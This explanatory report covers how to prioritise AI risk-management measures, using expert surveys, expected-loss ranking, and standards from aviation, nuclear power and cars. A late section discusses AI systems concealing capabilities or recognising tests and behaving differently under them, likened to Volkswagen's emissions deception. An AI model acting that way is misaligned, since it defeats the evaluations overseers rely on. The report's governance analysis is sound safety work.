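| Measure | Lowest and highest agreement across the four areas | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70% to 91% | 21 |
| Risk assessment before deployment | 70% to 86% | 16 |
| Third-party audits of models before deployment | 62% to 87% | 25 |
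| External assessment of how a company tests its models | 63% to 83% | 20 |
| Whistleblower protection | 66% to 75% | 9 |
| Governance structures such as a board risk committee | 59% to 79% | 20 |
| Thresholds for intolerable risk, set by a third party | 51% to 78% | 27 |
| Filtering of inputs and outputs | 51% to 84% | 33 |

Third-party audits were the most popular choice for the combination of ten, with almost two-thirds of the experts including them.

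Support for filtering varied most between risk areas. Much of this variation could be because a filter can look for malware or the genome of a virus, while bias may show up only across thousands of answers that each look harmless. Support for whistleblower protection varied least, perhaps because an employee can report any kind of problem. In written comments, some experts doubted that auditors would detect biases or slowly developing risks, and thought that emergency drills suited sudden crises better than gradual harm to democracy.

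Differences between experts from different fields are harder to interpret. Uuk and colleagues report strong agreement across fields on audits, incident reporting and pre-deployment risk assessment. But 29 of the 76 respondents worked on AI safety and only 8 on critical infrastructure, so if one infrastructure expert changed their mind, that group's result would move by 12.5 percentage points. Every respondent also rated all four risk areas, so the figures on bias include the views of biological weapons specialists.

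The percentages show how many experts expected a measure to help, but not how much. If 91% agree that incident reporting would effectively reduce a risk, they might all expect only a modest improvement. A measure that half the experts considered transformative and the other half useless would score only 50%.

The experts also had to assume favourable conditions, in which the law required each measure, companies carried it out well and a competent regulator oversaw them. This helps separate the merit of a measure from how well it is carried out, but a developer acting voluntarily should expect a smaller effect. Several respondents made the same point in their comments.

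Feasibility looked high, since no more than 9% of the experts marked any measure as infeasible. But they could choose that option only for gaps in scientific or technical understanding, not for cost or political obstacles. People from industry might have known more about those obstacles, but only six respondents (7.9%) came from industry.

Uuk and colleagues did not fully consider costs, and they warn that agreeing a measure is effective does not mean endorsing its adoption. When Saeri and colleagues published the Delphi results in June 2026, they described a similar study of the effectiveness and tractability of mitigations as future work.

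### From effects to effect per unit of cost

The company with the email assistant could limit how many messages each customer may send. This would take one month of staff time and cut the chance of the phishing campaign from 20% to 10%. The company could also commission a security review of the mailbox system, which would take four months and cut the chance of the large breach from 0.1% to 0.08%.

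| | Sending limits (risk A) | Security review (risk B) | Better security review (risk B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance before | 20% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Chance after | 10% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Reduction in expected loss | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Cost in months | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Reduction per month | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.25 |

The sending limits rank first because they reduce risk by 1.0 units per month, compared with 0.5 for the review, even though they address the smaller risk. The two measures would tie if the review brought the chance of a breach down to 0.06%, and the review would rank first at 0.05%.

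If the figures are chances per year, the company has to know whether the review would leave it with one breach in 1,250 years or one in 2,000. Breaches this rare can't be counted to find the rate, so the company has to estimate it from indirect evidence, such as how many known flaws a similar review detects, or rely on someone's judgement.

The ratio isn't always the right guide either. When a team can't carry out only part of a measure, it has to compare combinations of complete measures that fit its budget. Suppose the company has four months of staff time. The weaker review would take all four months and remove 2 units of expected loss, while the sending limits would take one month and remove 1 unit. The company should choose the review unless it can find another measure that removes more than 1 unit in the remaining three months.

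According to Saeri and colleagues, ISO 31000 advises organisations to rank risks by impact weighted by likelihood, and then to allocate effort in proportion to expected harm. This can misdirect spending, because B would get five times as much effort as A even if nobody knew a useful way to spend it. The calculation should instead use the amount of harm a measure would remove.

The ranking also depends on whose losses count, and most of the damage from B would fall on customers. If the company would lose only 100 of the 10,000 units, even the better review would save it just 0.05 units, or 0.0125 per month. From the company's point of view, the sending limits would then be 80 times as good a use of time, provided it bears the whole loss from A. For society, the review would still be the better choice. So a drafter who asks companies to rank by expected loss has to specify that losses to other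 people count.

Companies' public statements suggest this problem is real. *Unmitigated* (2026) compares the AI risks that the world's largest companies acknowledge with the severity ratings from the Delphi study, and finds no relationship. Under the scenario with pragmatic mitigations, the correlation was −0.26 (95% interval −0.65 to 0.20), where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings. But companies may be thinking of harm to themselves while the experts were thinking of harm to society, and a company can manage a risk without mentioning it publicly.

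### Nine steps for every developer

A ranking like this needs figures that a developer may not have. In the 2025 profile, Barrett and colleagues instead name nine high-priority steps as the "baseline or minimum expectations" for anyone who uses it. The steps correspond to 11 of the 72 subcategories in the NIST framework. The last column below gives a rough match with the eight priority measures from the survey.

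| High-priority step | NIST subcategories | Closest survey measure |
|---|---|---|
| Check or update the steps below before deciding whether to go ahead with a major stage of development or deployment | Manage 1.1 | Risk assessment before deployment |
| Take responsibility for the tasks that your organisation has the information or ability to do, especially where others have less | Govern 2.1 | None |
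| Set risk-tolerance thresholds to prevent unacceptable risks | Map 1.5 | Thresholds for intolerable risk, though a third party sets those |
| Identify foreseeable uses, misuses and abuses, and their possible impacts | Map 1.1 | Risk assessment before deployment |
| Identify whether the model could lead to significant, severe or catastrophic impacts | Map 5.1 | Risk assessment before deployment |
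| Use red teams and adversarial testing to find dangerous capabilities and weaknesses | Measure 1.1 | Third-party audits, if outsiders do the testing |
| Track important risks even if nobody can measure them yet | Measure 1.1 and 3.2 | None |
| Apply controls throughout the model's life, such as independent audits, gradual scaling and red-teaming | Manage 1.3, 2.3 and 2.4 | Third-party audits, as one example |
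| Include known risks in reports to downstream developers, regulators, users and affected communities | Govern 4.2 | Incident reporting, in part |

Barrett and colleagues add that developers should record which controls they considered and why they chose the ones they did.

They only partly explain why they chose these nine steps. They say that some of NIST's outcomes seem to matter more than others for general-purpose models, and that the guidance ultimately rests on their own judgement. Their account of how they developed the profile mentions no vote, score or estimate of effect for selecting the nine, so a reader can't tell which other step came closest to being chosen, or why it was left out.

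The list has a sensible but unstated logic. Most of its steps involve finding risks, setting limits or passing on information. A developer has to do these things before it can rank anything. The calculation for A and B, for example, could not begin until someone had noticed both risks and estimated their size. Such steps are worth including because they improve later decisions, so it would be odd to rank them against sending limits by harm removed per month.

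The step on controls sets a weaker minimum because it lets developers choose "as appropriate" among measures as different as independent audits and red-teaming. None of the nine steps explicitly includes whistleblower protection, which at least 66% of the surveyed experts considered effective in every risk area. This may be partly because the survey assumed legal duties and a regulator, while the profile is for developers who choose to follow it.

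It is important to explain why actions were selected as priorities, because other people build on the selection. For example, *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) assesses Microsoft's public documents against indicators that it based on high-priority risk-management actions for AI agents. A judgement about where developers should start can become part of a test of a company's behaviour. A sentence explaining each priority would let later users decide whether the judgement suits their purpose.

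### What to do when nobody knows the effect

For most AI safeguards, nobody can fill in the row for "chance after" with any confidence. A team can instead write down a range and check whether the ranking changes. Suppose the security review might leave the chance of a breach at either 0.08% or 0.05%. It would then remove either 0.5 or 1.25 units per month, while the sending limits remove 1.0. If both outcomes are equally likely, the review averages 0.875, so the limits still rank higher. The review would match the limits only if the team were two-thirds confident of the better result. The team might therefore ask the reviewers for results from similar systems before committing four months to the review.

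The size of the risk may be even less certain than the effect of the measure. If the chance of the breach could be anywhere from 0.01% to 1%, and the review halves it, the benefit ranges from 0.125 to 12.5 units per month. That range is so wide that arguing about whether the review removes 40% or 60% of the risk is a waste of time. It makes more sense to choose measures that do reasonably well across most of the range, and to favour those that are cheap or easy to reverse.

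Measures also affect one another, so their combined benefit rarely equals the sum of their separate benefits. If sending limits and a phishing filter each halve risk A and work independently, the first removes 1 unit of expected loss and the second only 0.5, because less risk remains. If both stop the same messages, the second removes nothing. Some measures are useful only together. Uuk and colleagues note that a ban on high-stakes applications requires "know-your-customer" checks, in which the provider verifies who its users are. Experts marked those checks as infeasible more often than any other measure, though only 9% did so. If a list recommended the ban without the checks, companies could not enforce it.

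The question about combinations of ten measures was a good attempt to deal with this. The ban ranked higher there than on its own, while access for outside researchers ranked lower. Uuk and colleagues caution that these shifts may reflect inconsistent answers to a long survey. The published percentages show how often experts chose each measure, but not which measures they chose together. The eight priorities were therefore popular individually, but there may have been no expert who would have picked them as a set.

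Risks also overlap. Saeri and colleagues point out that an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon could fall under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Adding up the chances for all 24 risks would count some catastrophes twice. Ranking each risk separately can also undervalue measures that work against several at once, such as protecting a model's weights from theft. A drafter can reduce this problem by listing every risk that each measure affects before comparing measures.

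Even an effective recommendation adds little if developers already follow it. In the 2025 evidence scan, Saeri and colleagues called for further work to determine whether rarely mentioned measures are actually neglected. If they are, a recommendation could make more difference there than in an area that already gets a lot of attention, such as auditing.

Some risks will have no usable numbers. In a spreadsheet, an empty cell usually counts as zero, which puts the least understood risks at the bottom of the ranking. The Berkeley step on tracking unmeasured risks guards against this. Its examples are data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data, and badly specified objectives. A team could list such risks separately and review that list whenever it reviews the ranking, so that the risks with numbers don't take all its attention.

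### How far to rely on expert judgement

Every method so far depends on someone's judgement. The Delphi panel estimated probabilities, the survey respondents gave opinions on effectiveness, and Barrett and colleagues chose the nine steps themselves. All the important values in the expected-loss calculation also involve judgement.

Relying on expert judgment is reasonable here because a catastrophe that has never happened has no past frequency to measure, and waiting for data would mean waiting until the harm occurs. Experts also know about capabilities and failures that have not yet produced public incidents. The Delphi method avoids some of the usual problems of committees, since people who answer anonymously have less reason to defer to the most senior person. Experts who had misread a definition could also correct their answers in a later round.

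There are serious objections to relying on the panel's estimates, though. The panelists were specialists in AI risk, and some were volunteers, who may worry more than their colleagues. Saeri and colleagues cite research in which specialists gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. Forecasting tournaments have also produced far lower probabilities of an AI catastrophe by 2030, from 0.01% to 0.35%, but their threshold was about 800 million deaths instead of one million, so the difference is weak evidence that the panel overestimated the risk.

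Agreement between the studies is also weaker confirmation than it appears, because the studies overlap in much the same way as the earlier sources of candidate practices. Four members of the Berkeley team co-wrote the Delphi study, and many of that study's co-authors sat on the panel. Uuk commented on the Berkeley profile, and the 27 measures in the 2024 survey draw on that profile and on the 2023 survey by Schuett and colleagues. Noemi Dreksler co-wrote both surveys.

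Some of the questions require value judgments. To use a single severity scale, someone had to place more than a million deaths at the same level as a permanent authoritarian regime. An expert on cyberattacks has no special authority to make that comparison, and the people who would be harmed have a fair claim to a say in it. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not be equivalent across kinds of harm.

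Expert judgement can identify a group of large risks and a group of promising measures, but it is too imprecise to put the items within either group in exact order. Drafters should therefore publish priorities in two or three tiers, with separate entries for the size of the risk, the expected effect, the cost and the reasons for each estimate. If someone later measures how many attacks a filter stops, they can replace the estimate of its effect without having to guess how the drafters arrived at the rest of the ranking.

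## Testing recommendations against safety-critical industries

The experts who ranked AI risks and safeguards had little data on how well the safeguards work. Aviation, nuclear power and medical devices have had decades of accidents to learn from, so comparing the recommendations with practices in those industries is a way to check them without relying on agreement among AI experts. This check is useful because, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out, ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001 mainly address narrow AI systems, and some newer practices for the most capable models may undermine established risk management.

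Copying the older industries is risky too, because their practices can depend on conditions that people in those industries don't think to mention. For example, aircraft engineers can assume that a wing won't behave better because it is being tested, which may not be true of an AI model.

### How to make the comparison

A drafter can compare a recommendation with an older practice in five steps:

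1. Find the corresponding practice in the other industry.
2. State the hazard it controls.
3. List the assumptions that make it work there.
4. Check whether each assumption holds for the AI system.
5. Keep the practice, adapt it so that it no longer needs the failed assumption, or reject it.

Suppose a drafter wants developers to run two filters on a chatbot's answers, so that one catches what the other misses. The car safety standard ISO 26262 highly recommends a similar practice, "independent parallel redundancy", for the riskiest parts of a car. The practice protects against a single fault that disables the only safeguard, and its main assumption is that the two safeguards rarely fail together. If each filter misses 1% of dangerous answers and the misses are independent, only 0.01% get past both. But two filters built on the same language model probably miss many of the same answers. If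 the second filter misses half of what the first one misses, 0.5% get through, which is 50 times as many.

The practice therefore needs adapting. For pedestrian recognition, *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) suggests redundant recognisers that use different models and different training data. The drafter could likewise recommend two filters that differ in these ways, and ask developers to measure how many dangerous answers get past both.

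The reason an assumption fails also matters. Ziosi and colleagues divide the open problems in AI risk management into missing scientific consensus, conflict with established frameworks, and poor implementation of what people already agree on. A missing test method may require more research, but poor implementation is no reason to reject a practice.

The drafter should check what the AI recommendation lacks compared with the industry standard, which can reveal omissions. The drafter should also check what the industry standard can't cover, to avoid assuming that the older industry is always right.

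### Hazard analysis in medical devices

ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, requires manufacturers to document a device's intended use and its reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning unintended use that they could readily predict from human behaviour. The manufacturer then traces each hazard through a sequence of events to a harm. A nurse programming an infusion pump, for example, might enter 50 instead of 5.0, giving the patient ten times the intended dose. If this happened in one infusion in 10,000 and injured the patient one time in 20, the risk of injury from this error would be one in 200,000 infusions.

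The Berkeley misuse list lacks several things this standard provides, including the steps that lead from misuse to harm. An entry such as "a customer has the assistant send phishing emails" stops at the misuse. Adding that a recipient opens the email, enters a password and loses money would show more places to intervene.

ISO 14971 also ranks safeguards by preference. Manufacturers should first make the design itself safer, then add protective measures, and rely on warnings or training last. For the hypothetical email assistant, developers would first prevent it from emailing strangers, then add a phishing filter, and last add a line to the terms of use. A drafter could add this order to the misuse guidance with very little change.

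After dealing with individual risks, a device manufacturer also has to judge the remaining risk as a whole, and it is easy to overlook that recommendations omit this step. Suppose the company with the assistant accepts 40 misuse cases, each with an independent 1% chance of causing serious harm in a year. Each decision might look reasonable on its own, but the chance of at least one serious harm that year would be about 33% (1 − 0.99^40).

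The medical standard works best for products with limited uses. A pump delivers fluid to a patient, and its manufacturer can watch nurses use it. A language model's possible uses depend on what people type, which tools they connect and what other software it works with. Ziosi and colleagues describe the methods for anticipating misuse of such systems as immature, and report that most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios. Attackers make misuse harder to predict because they look for behaviour the designers did not expect.

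A drafter can keep the order of safeguards and the check on overall risk, because neither requires a complete list of uses. The list needs adapting, and a developer could organise it by the model's capabilities and tools and repeat the search whenever either changes.

Drafters should also adopt the safety field's definition of risk. As Ziosi and colleagues explain, ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while ISO/IEC Guide 51, which covers safety in standards, defines it by the probability and severity of harm. Under the first definition, a company could treat a phishing risk by insuring itself against lawsuits, even though this would not reduce the victims' financial losses.

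### Integrity levels and the analysis of ISO 26262

IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, grades safety functions into four safety integrity levels by how much people depend on them. For a function that operates continuously, the lowest level allows fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, and the highest allows fewer than one per 100 million hours.

ISO 26262 adapts this idea to cars. Engineers rate a hazardous event by how badly it could injure someone, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could control it. These ratings produce a level from A to D, with D the most demanding. Steering that turns by itself at motorway speed would typically be a D. The level then applies to the safety requirements for the parts involved and determines how rigorously engineers must work. This link between rating and rigour is worth adopting, because a rating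 of "high" on the Berkeley impact scale doesn't by itself require any particular amount of testing.

The link depends on assumptions about software, which Salay and colleagues examined in 2017. They found five areas where machine learning caused trouble.

| Area | What the standard assumed | What machine learning changed |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards | Harm comes from a malfunction. | A driver may stop paying attention because the system usually works well. |
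| Faults | Engineers look for ordinary software faults. | Faults can lie in the training data or the learning method, although the failure is still a wrong output. |
| Specification | Engineers can fully specify what a component should do. | Training examples are incomplete, and nobody can write a complete rule for recognising a pedestrian. |
| Structure | The system consists of stable parts that engineers can check separately. | A single network may do everything, and retraining can change its internal structure. |
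| Techniques | Engineers write the program as code. | Many of the required techniques have no equivalent in a trained model. |

The last assessment covered the 34 techniques in the standard that apply to individual software components. About 40% did not apply to machine learning at all. For example, a rule against using the same variable name for several purposes is meaningless for a neural network. Others needed adapting, but many worked unchanged because they test a component from the outside.

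Salay and colleagues recommended that the standard state the intent of each technique. For example, the rule on variable names exists to help people understand the code and find mistakes, so the standard could instead require an accepted method of making the component clearer. They also suggested partial specifications for pedestrians, such as a height of less than nine feet, which is not enough to identify a pedestrian but could eliminate some false detections. They advised against encouraging the use of a single network to turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands.

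That advice is hard to apply to general-purpose models, because a large language model is also one trained network, with no separately engineered parts for law, medicine or code and no single function to grade. Drafters can still adapt the practice by grading each use or dangerous capability and basing the amount of testing and outside review on the grade. They should not attach the failure rates in IEC 61508 to those grades, because nobody has shown that more testing of a language model achieves those rates.

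### From the 2017 analysis to today's standards

Researchers and standards bodies have since addressed some of the 2017 findings. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) adapted each requirement in the software part of ISO 26262 for supervised learning and proposed new requirements to fill the gaps. ISO 21448 later covered hazards that arise when a car's systems work as designed but the design is not good enough.

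ISO published its main document on AI in cars, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, in December 2024. It is a publicly available specification, which needs less agreement than a full International Standard. The document covers unsafe vehicle behaviour caused by errors or inadequate outputs of the vehicle's AI components. It focuses on machine learning but doesn't cover particular methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail.

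*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 together to an AI component that estimates how much charge is left in a battery. The first step is to decide which parts of the system ISO 26262 still covers and which need the tailored rules in ISO/PAS 8800. The AI model and the system around it fall under ISO/PAS 8800, while conventional hardware and software can stay under ISO 26262. This division is clean partly because the component has one narrow task and no complex sensors.

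Automated driving is a harder case. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that engineers have already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into targets for its AI component. Engineers can't work out how many pedestrians a camera system may miss from a limit on fatal crashes per million kilometres alone, because the answer also depends on the other sensors, the brakes and the traffic. No such translation exists yet for cars that drive themselves under some conditions and hand control back to a human. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) finds that ISO/PAS 8800 has the most comprehensive guidance on machine learning, but that the existing standards together don't fully cover the weaknesses of neural networks.

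ISO has already decided to replace the document, which it marked for revision on 10 February 2026. It has abandoned an earlier plan for two new specifications. On 7 October it registered two projects for full International Standards. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define the vocabulary, and *Part 2* will set general requirements for any AI technology, leaving details to later parts. Both projects are at an early stage.

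Cross-industry work is also unfinished. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469, distinguishes three uses of AI: inside a safety function, in equipment that a conventional safety function protects, and as a tool for designing safety functions. This helps drafters because the second use can avoid much of the difficulty of assessing an AI model. For example, if ordinary software stops an AI purchasing agent from paying an unapproved vendor, an auditor can test that software without understanding the model.

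The successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will have separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. According to BSI, the reason for the project is that general standards on functional safety don't comprehensively cover AI. *Artificial intelligence*, a notice from the German standards body DIN, describes the requirements as for use alongside those standards. The examples were still a committee draft when the comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*.

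### Numerical targets in aviation and nuclear power

Some industries set a limit on how often a disaster may happen. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) cites the US Federal Aviation Administration's limit for catastrophic failures of less than one per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flight. The limit applies to each kind of catastrophic failure, not to the whole aircraft. Regulators started from about one serious accident per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of these to the aircraft's systems. That gave one per 10 million flight hours, which they divided among roughly 100 possible kinds of catastrophic failure.

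*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) cites a US goal that the risk of death from nuclear reactor accidents stay below 0.1% of certain other risks that people face. A reactor design must also be shown to have an expected frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years. This limit applies to each reactor, so if 400 reactors each just met it, the world could expect a damaged core about every 25 years.

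These targets protect the public from a company that would accept more risk than the people it exposes would. Most AI recommendations lack an equivalent and leave each company to set its own risk tolerance. Wasil and colleagues propose that regulators set limits, which developers must show they meet before developing or deploying a high-risk system. Their illustrative thresholds are 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons and for widespread loss of control, and 1 in 1,000 for an economic shock. These thresholds have no time period. A working rule would need one, because 1 in 100,000 per year is a much looser limit than 1 in 100,000 per century.

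Showing that a system meets such a limit is difficult. If a system runs for *n* hours without a failure, the usual 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/*n* per hour. Direct evidence for a rate of one in a billion per hour would therefore take about three billion hours without a failure. Aviation engineers avoid such long tests by calculating a system's failure rate from the failure rates of its parts. If two independent devices each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance of both failing in that hour is 1 in 10 billion.

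The calculation needs known failure rates, a good understanding of how failures combine, and safeguards that are independent enough of each other. General-purpose AI doesn't reliably have any of these. Misuse also differs from random failure because a working method of bypassing a safeguard can spread online, and the rate of successful attacks may suddenly multiply.

Drafters can keep the principle that someone other than the developer sets the limit and the developer has to make the case that it is met. They can also adapt the number, using it to compare decisions and expose assumptions. But they should reject any wording that lets a company claim to have demonstrated a one-in-100,000 risk when the figure comes from a series of expert guesses.

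### Independent assurance

Under IEC 61508, the people who assess a safety function must be more independent as its integrity level rises. An independent person may be enough at the lowest level, while the highest requires an independent organisation. This reduces the risk that people under pressure to finish a product will judge their own work too kindly.

This scale would improve AI recommendations that call only for an "independent audit". A colleague from another team might be enough for a low-impact chatbot, but a model that could help someone build a weapon should have assessors from outside the company whose income doesn't depend on a favourable result.

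The practice assumes that assessors have enough access, knowledge and authority, as well as accepted criteria for judging the system. A company can arrange the first three, but spending more won't immediately produce agreed criteria for a safe general-purpose model. Bisconti and Galisai suggest an assurance case, a structured argument that links each safety claim to its evidence and states the remaining risk. Developers would update it after retraining or a change in operating conditions. An assessor could then challenge individual claims without having to certify that the model is safe.

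In October 2026, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* combined practices from safety-critical industries with legal interpretation. The report concerns Commitment 8 of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models. Measure 8.1 requires companies to allocate four responsibilities for systemic risk. Measure 8.2 requires them to provide the necessary staff, money, information and computing power, and Measure 8.3 requires them to promote a healthy risk culture. The report focuses on Measure 8.1 because it most needs clarification.

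The Commission's legal analysis considers the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of the rule. It also applies proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that a rule should be interpreted so that it has practical effect. The report then notes how the measures reflect best practice in safety-critical industries, and uses both analyses to set priorities for companies and create a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

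The two kinds of analysis can correct each other. Suppose a small company wants the manager who owns a risk to also provide assurance on it. The purpose of assurance and the practice of other industries both count against this, even if a literal reading might allow it. Proportionality might, however, allow the company to hire a part-time outside auditor instead of creating a department.

The table pairs the four responsibilities with roles that Campos and colleagues describe. The pairing and the checks are illustrative and do not come from the Commission's checklist.

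| Responsibility | Possible holder | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Risk oversight | A committee of the board | Minutes show that the committee discussed the model's main risks before release. |
| Risk ownership | A senior manager for each risk | Every serious entry in the risk register has one named owner. |
| Risk support and monitoring | A chief risk officer and a central risk team | The officer owns none of the risks on which they advise. |
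| Risk assurance | Internal and external auditors | The auditors report to the board committee, not to the managers they audit. |

### A whole framework built by transfer

Campos and colleagues, mostly at the non-profit SaferAI, applied this kind of comparison to an entire risk management process. They were responding to AI companies' safety policies, which generally did not refer to the literature on risk management and lacked well-defined risk tolerances. Their framework has four components.

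Risk identification combines known risks from the literature, open-ended red teaming and risk modelling. The modelling methods come from nuclear power and aviation. An event tree starts with something going wrong and follows the possible consequences, while a fault tree starts with a disaster and works back to its causes. Campos and colleagues adapted these into step-by-step scenarios of how a model's capabilities could lead to harm. They added red teaming without fixed categories because scenarios can miss new routes to harm. For example, a model that learned little about dangerous biology in training might still help with it if a user can give it long technical documents.

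Risk analysis and evaluation starts from a risk tolerance, which the developer translates into the paired risk and control indicators described earlier. Campos and colleagues would prefer a regulator to set the tolerance, as in aviation, and to express it as probability and severity. Until that is possible, they accept a description of a scenario with a numerical probability attached. One of their examples allows at most a 10% yearly chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. If the chance were 10% each year, independent of other years, the chance of at least one such event in ten years would be about 65%, so the example's format is more useful than its limit.

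Risk treatment covers measures to control access to the model, safeguards on its use, and what Campos and colleagues call assurance processes, which provide positive evidence that a model with dangerous capabilities won't cause harm. As of early 2025, nobody had demonstrated an assurance process that gave strong guarantees for large language models. Under the framework, a developer that can't achieve the required level of control must pause development.

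The fourth component, risk governance, draws heavily on finance and the rules for listed companies. It includes named risk owners, a chief risk officer, a board committee and internal audit. It also includes aviation's "just culture", in which staff can report problems without retaliation. Listed companies in the United States must disclose risks to their business, and Campos and colleagues extend this requirement to risks that an AI company's products create for society.

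They also moved monitoring earlier than in aviation, because an AI system might cause harm during training, whereas an aircraft can't crash before it flies. They recommend doing most of the risk work before the final training run, partly because security measures take time to build and partly because commercial pressure grows as the release approaches.

Much of the framework's quantitative part is still a plan. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that researchers lack a detailed understanding of how AI harms would occur, and that current methods can't rigorously show that the chosen thresholds keep risk within the tolerance. The framework can still be used to identify missing practices. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) turns it into 65 criteria for assessing companies.

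### Does AI differ too much?

A sceptic could accept all these adaptations and still think the comparison is misguided. Stelling and colleagues point out that other high-risk industries improved their practices by learning from accidents. This approach may not work for AI if a first accident could be irreversible or global, or if capabilities improve before safeguards are ready. An advanced system might also conceal what it can do. The table shows how four differences affect the practices above.

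| Difference | Hazard analysis | Integrity levels | Numerical targets | Independent assurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended uses | The list is never complete. | The model has no single function to grade. | The total leaves out unknown uses. | Assessors have more to examine. |
| Sudden new capabilities | The developer must repeat it often. | A grade can become outdated. | Estimates for the last model may not apply to the next. | Assessors must return. |
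| No history of failure rates | Scenarios can replace some of the missing history. | Nobody knows how much rigour is enough. | Estimates rest on judgement. | Independence still helps, but criteria are weaker. |
| Different behaviour under test | Tests may miss a hazard. | A passed test may mean little. | Measured rates may be too low. | The assessors can be misled too. |

Time alone will not make up for AI's missing history, because even an accurate record would describe older models with different capabilities. Several generations of models without a catastrophe would therefore not show that the next is probably safe. Wasil and colleagues quote the physicist Richard Feynman on the *Challenger* space shuttle, whose seals had been damaged on earlier flights. Feynman argued that surviving a fault nobody fully understands does not guarantee surviving it again.

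The possibility that a system behaves differently under test is the most troubling item in the table because it undermines the evidence for the others. Wasil and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems can sometimes recognise a test environment, and experts who expect more powerful systems to be better at it. The car industry, which is also regulated, has had a similar problem. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less while the tests ran. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road, and European regulators later added road tests. AI developers can similarly compare how a system behaves in tests with how it behaves in monitored use. But Volkswagen's engineers wrote the deception into code that investigators could find, whereas a model might acquire such behaviour in training without anyone intending it.

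These differences are a strong argument against copying numerical methods, but a weaker one against copying governance practices. A company can assign different people to release and audit a model, and protect employees who report faults, without knowing a failure rate, listing every use or predicting the next capability. These practices address human problems that AI companies also have, such as deadlines, conflicts of interest and bad news that never reaches the board.

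Stelling and colleagues found some support for this reply. They calculated that a company matching the best of twelve AI companies on every criterion would score 75% for governance but only 28% for risk analysis and evaluation. They suggest that governance may be able to use precedents from other industries, while AI risk analysis may need methods that are still in development.

The result shows that companies can commit to these governance practices in writing, but not that the practices reduce risk. Companies may also find it easier to promise a committee than to give a defensible probability. Adoption is low in both areas, with median scores of 20% for governance and 17% for risk analysis. The evidence isn't fully independent either, since Siméon Campos co-wrote the framework, the assessment based on it and the paper on affirmative safety.

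Governance also can't make up for missing technical knowledge. A board committee may be independent, well informed about the company and willing to stop a release, yet have no reliable test result to act on. So a drafter who borrows a committee or an audit from another industry should also specify what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. Under the affirmative approach of Wasil and colleagues, the developer would have to wait, because it bears the burden of showing that the risk is acceptable.

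## Trying recommendations on real developers

A recommendation that compares well with practices in aviation and nuclear power can still fail when an AI company first uses it, because staff may misread it, skip it or carry it out badly. Trials with real developers can reveal these problems, but a successful trial can mean four different things.

Guidance on keeping a misuse list, for example, can succeed in four ways. People understand the guidance if two teams that read it produce the same kind of list. A company follows it by keeping the list and reviewing it before each release. The company follows it well if the list includes most of the misuses that an outside red team can find, and if someone deals with the serious ones. The guidance reduces harm if fewer people lose money to phishing than would have without it. A company can achieve any of the earlier results without the later ones.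 Most trials so far have examined whether developers follow guidance, or say they do.

### What each kind of trial can show

| Trial | What happens | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | Experts read a draft and comment on it. | Errors, gaps and confusing wording | Experts may understand a text that its intended users don't. |
| User testing | People from the intended audience try to carry out the guidance without the drafters' help. | Whether they understand it, and how long it takes | People doing a trial task have no release deadline. |
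| Retrospective test | Someone applies draft guidance to a model already released. | Whether the steps make sense for a real model, and how far the developer met them | Work that the developer never made public |
| Scored assessment | Researchers score companies' documents against fixed criteria. | What companies promise, and how precisely | Whether they keep the promises |
| Study inside an organisation | Researchers interview staff, watch them or work with them. | Whether staff use the guidance, and why | The organisation may be unusual, and people may describe their own work too kindly. |

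In a simple user test, a drafter could give the misuse guidance to two teams working on the same product and compare the misuses each team lists. If one team includes phishing emails and the other includes only attacks on the product itself, the guidance has not made clear that both count.

### The Berkeley retrospective tests

In 2023, Barrett and colleagues applied their profile to four language models already in use: OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2. For each model, they rated how far the developer had fulfilled each of the nine high-priority steps. The ratings were high, medium, low, or "unclear" when they found too little information. An appendix to the profile explains all 36 ratings.

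The "unclear" option keeps a developer's silence from counting as failure. A developer that said nothing about its risk tolerance might have had a strict one or none at all. Some steps also leave much more public evidence than others, as these illustrative examples show.

| Step | Public evidence that could support a rating | What an outsider can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Use red teams | A published account of who tested the model and what they found | Findings that the company left out |
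| Set risk-tolerance thresholds | A policy that states a limit | Limits that managers agreed in private |
| Check the steps before go/no-go decisions | A statement that managers reviewed the risks before release | Whether the review could have changed the decision |
| Report known risks | A model card, which is a public summary of a model's uses and limits | Reports to regulators or business customers |

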